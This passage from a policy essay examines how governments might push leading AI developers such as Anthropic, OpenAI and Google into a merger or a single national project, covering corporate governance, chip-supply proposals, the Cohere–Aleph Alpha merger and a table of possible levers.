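### Who would have to agree

At Anthropic, two small groups could decide a merger. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), most of the directors are elected by a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders, through a company of their own, hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Those matters probably include mergers, in which case the founders could block one that every other shareholder wanted. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

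Anthropic's directors also have more freedom to refuse a merger than the directors of an ordinary Delaware company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A director could cite that purpose to reject a profitable merger, or to accept a costly one that seemed safer for the world.

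OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the foundation as a charity, and both obtained commitments before they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. State officials might therefore be able to delay a merger or attach conditions to it, even if the federal government supported the merger.

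Elon Musk was due to control 85% of the votes at SpaceX after its listing, according to Semafor. His Class B shares also elect most of the board (SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026)). Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's two founders hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet. Other shareholders cannot remove these people, so officials could not threaten their jobs, as Henry Paulson threatened Ken Lewis's, unless officials had some other power to remove them.

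Google's AI business is a division of Alphabet with no shareholders or independent board of its own, so another developer could combine with it only if Alphabet sold it, moved it into a separate company or bought the other developer. A sale would be difficult because Google's AI teams share chips, data centres and data with its search engine, and Google builds its Gemini models into many of its products. A government that wanted to combine Google's AI work with OpenAI's would probably find it easier to press Alphabet to buy OpenAI. The same problem now applies to xAI, which was a separate company until it joined SpaceX.

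### Proposals for a single project

Some proposals would use access to chips to bring the leading developers together. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, and then "fold in remaining projects". Companies would have a reason to join because governments could limit who could acquire enough advanced chips for a large training run.

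Belfield argues that governments can control the supply of AI chips because so few companies provide it. Many steps in making the chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while the nuclear materials and equipment under international control have six to 59 manufacturers. He expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. He also accepts that the case for them would be much weaker if developers learned to make frontier models with far less compute.

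Such a scheme would work like China's rare-earth quotas. A developer that stayed outside the project would keep its staff and existing models but could not train a successor on the same scale. Staying independent would gradually become less worthwhile, so officials would not need to order a merger.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a faster method. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced projects at five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to the leader, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The scenario is fiction written as a forecast, and the companies do not merge, but it shows how far the Act's allocation power might extend.

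Centralisation would put the most capable models under one group of people. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". Belfield thinks an allied project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a big technology company or a single state. That would depend on whether the allies had a real veto, which the US government might be reluctant to give them.

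The government would also lose the benefits of competition. jhallard writes that the leading developers overtake one another within weeks or days, and that success depends heavily on luck and early research bets. A single project would have to choose among those bets before anyone knew which would succeed. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI when it excluded Claude, but it would have no second supplier in a dispute over a single project.

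Staff could leave, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors and many senior researchers are already rich. jhallard expects those with strong views about safety to go first, followed by people who joined for the money. By the time the government had full control, the company might no longer be at the frontier. He notes that Meta has offered researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars without catching up with the leaders, so high pay may not be enough to replace a team that has broken up.

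This is a former employee's thought experiment, and it could become less likely if one project had most of the chips, because researchers who left would have no comparable place in the United States to go. It could also become less likely as AI does more of the research, because a developer may then rely less on individual researchers. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research".

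### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

The nearest real case is the 2026 merger of two smaller companies, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, with government encouragement. Both sold AI systems to businesses and public bodies. Canada had pledged up to C$240 million in December 2024 to help Cohere obtain compute. Aleph Alpha had shifted that year from competing with the largest language models to helping organisations use AI.

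Governments that want an alternative to American AI can offer a merged company money and public contracts. That offer did not compel the merger unless one of the two companies risked losing support it already had. The merger is also weak evidence of what would happen with OpenAI or Anthropic, which have far more private customers and need a partner much less.

### How far each lever would reach

The second column of the table gives what developers are known to depend on. The other two columns are inference.

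| Lever | Dependence | Likely force towards a merger (inference) | Main obstacle (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue; about 0.15% of Anthropic's from its Pentagon agreement | Weak, except at SpaceX | Private customers, and the government's need for rockets |
| Pressure on compute suppliers | Anthropic and OpenAI rent compute from other companies | Strong if suppliers cooperate | Suppliers would lose billions of dollars |
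| Permits and federal land | New data centres need sites and electricity | Weak | Private land |
| Defense Production Act | Developers share a limited supply of chips | Strong, but indirect | Nobody has tested this use in court |
| Export rules on models | Anthropic disabled two models for every customer | Strong for a few months | Doubtful authority, and a weak link to any merger |
| Minority stake | Developers do not need the government as a shareholder | Weak | Founders' votes |
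| Seizure | None | Complete | Authority from Congress, and a price of perhaps $1 trillion |
| Rescue loan | Anthropic has $131 billion and commitments of about $800 billion | None now, strong in a crisis | Private investors are still paying |
| Pressure on directors | Trustees and founders control the decision | Weak | Officials cannot easily remove them |
| Chips only for a joint project | Large training runs need advanced chips | Very strong | A new law, and staff who leave |
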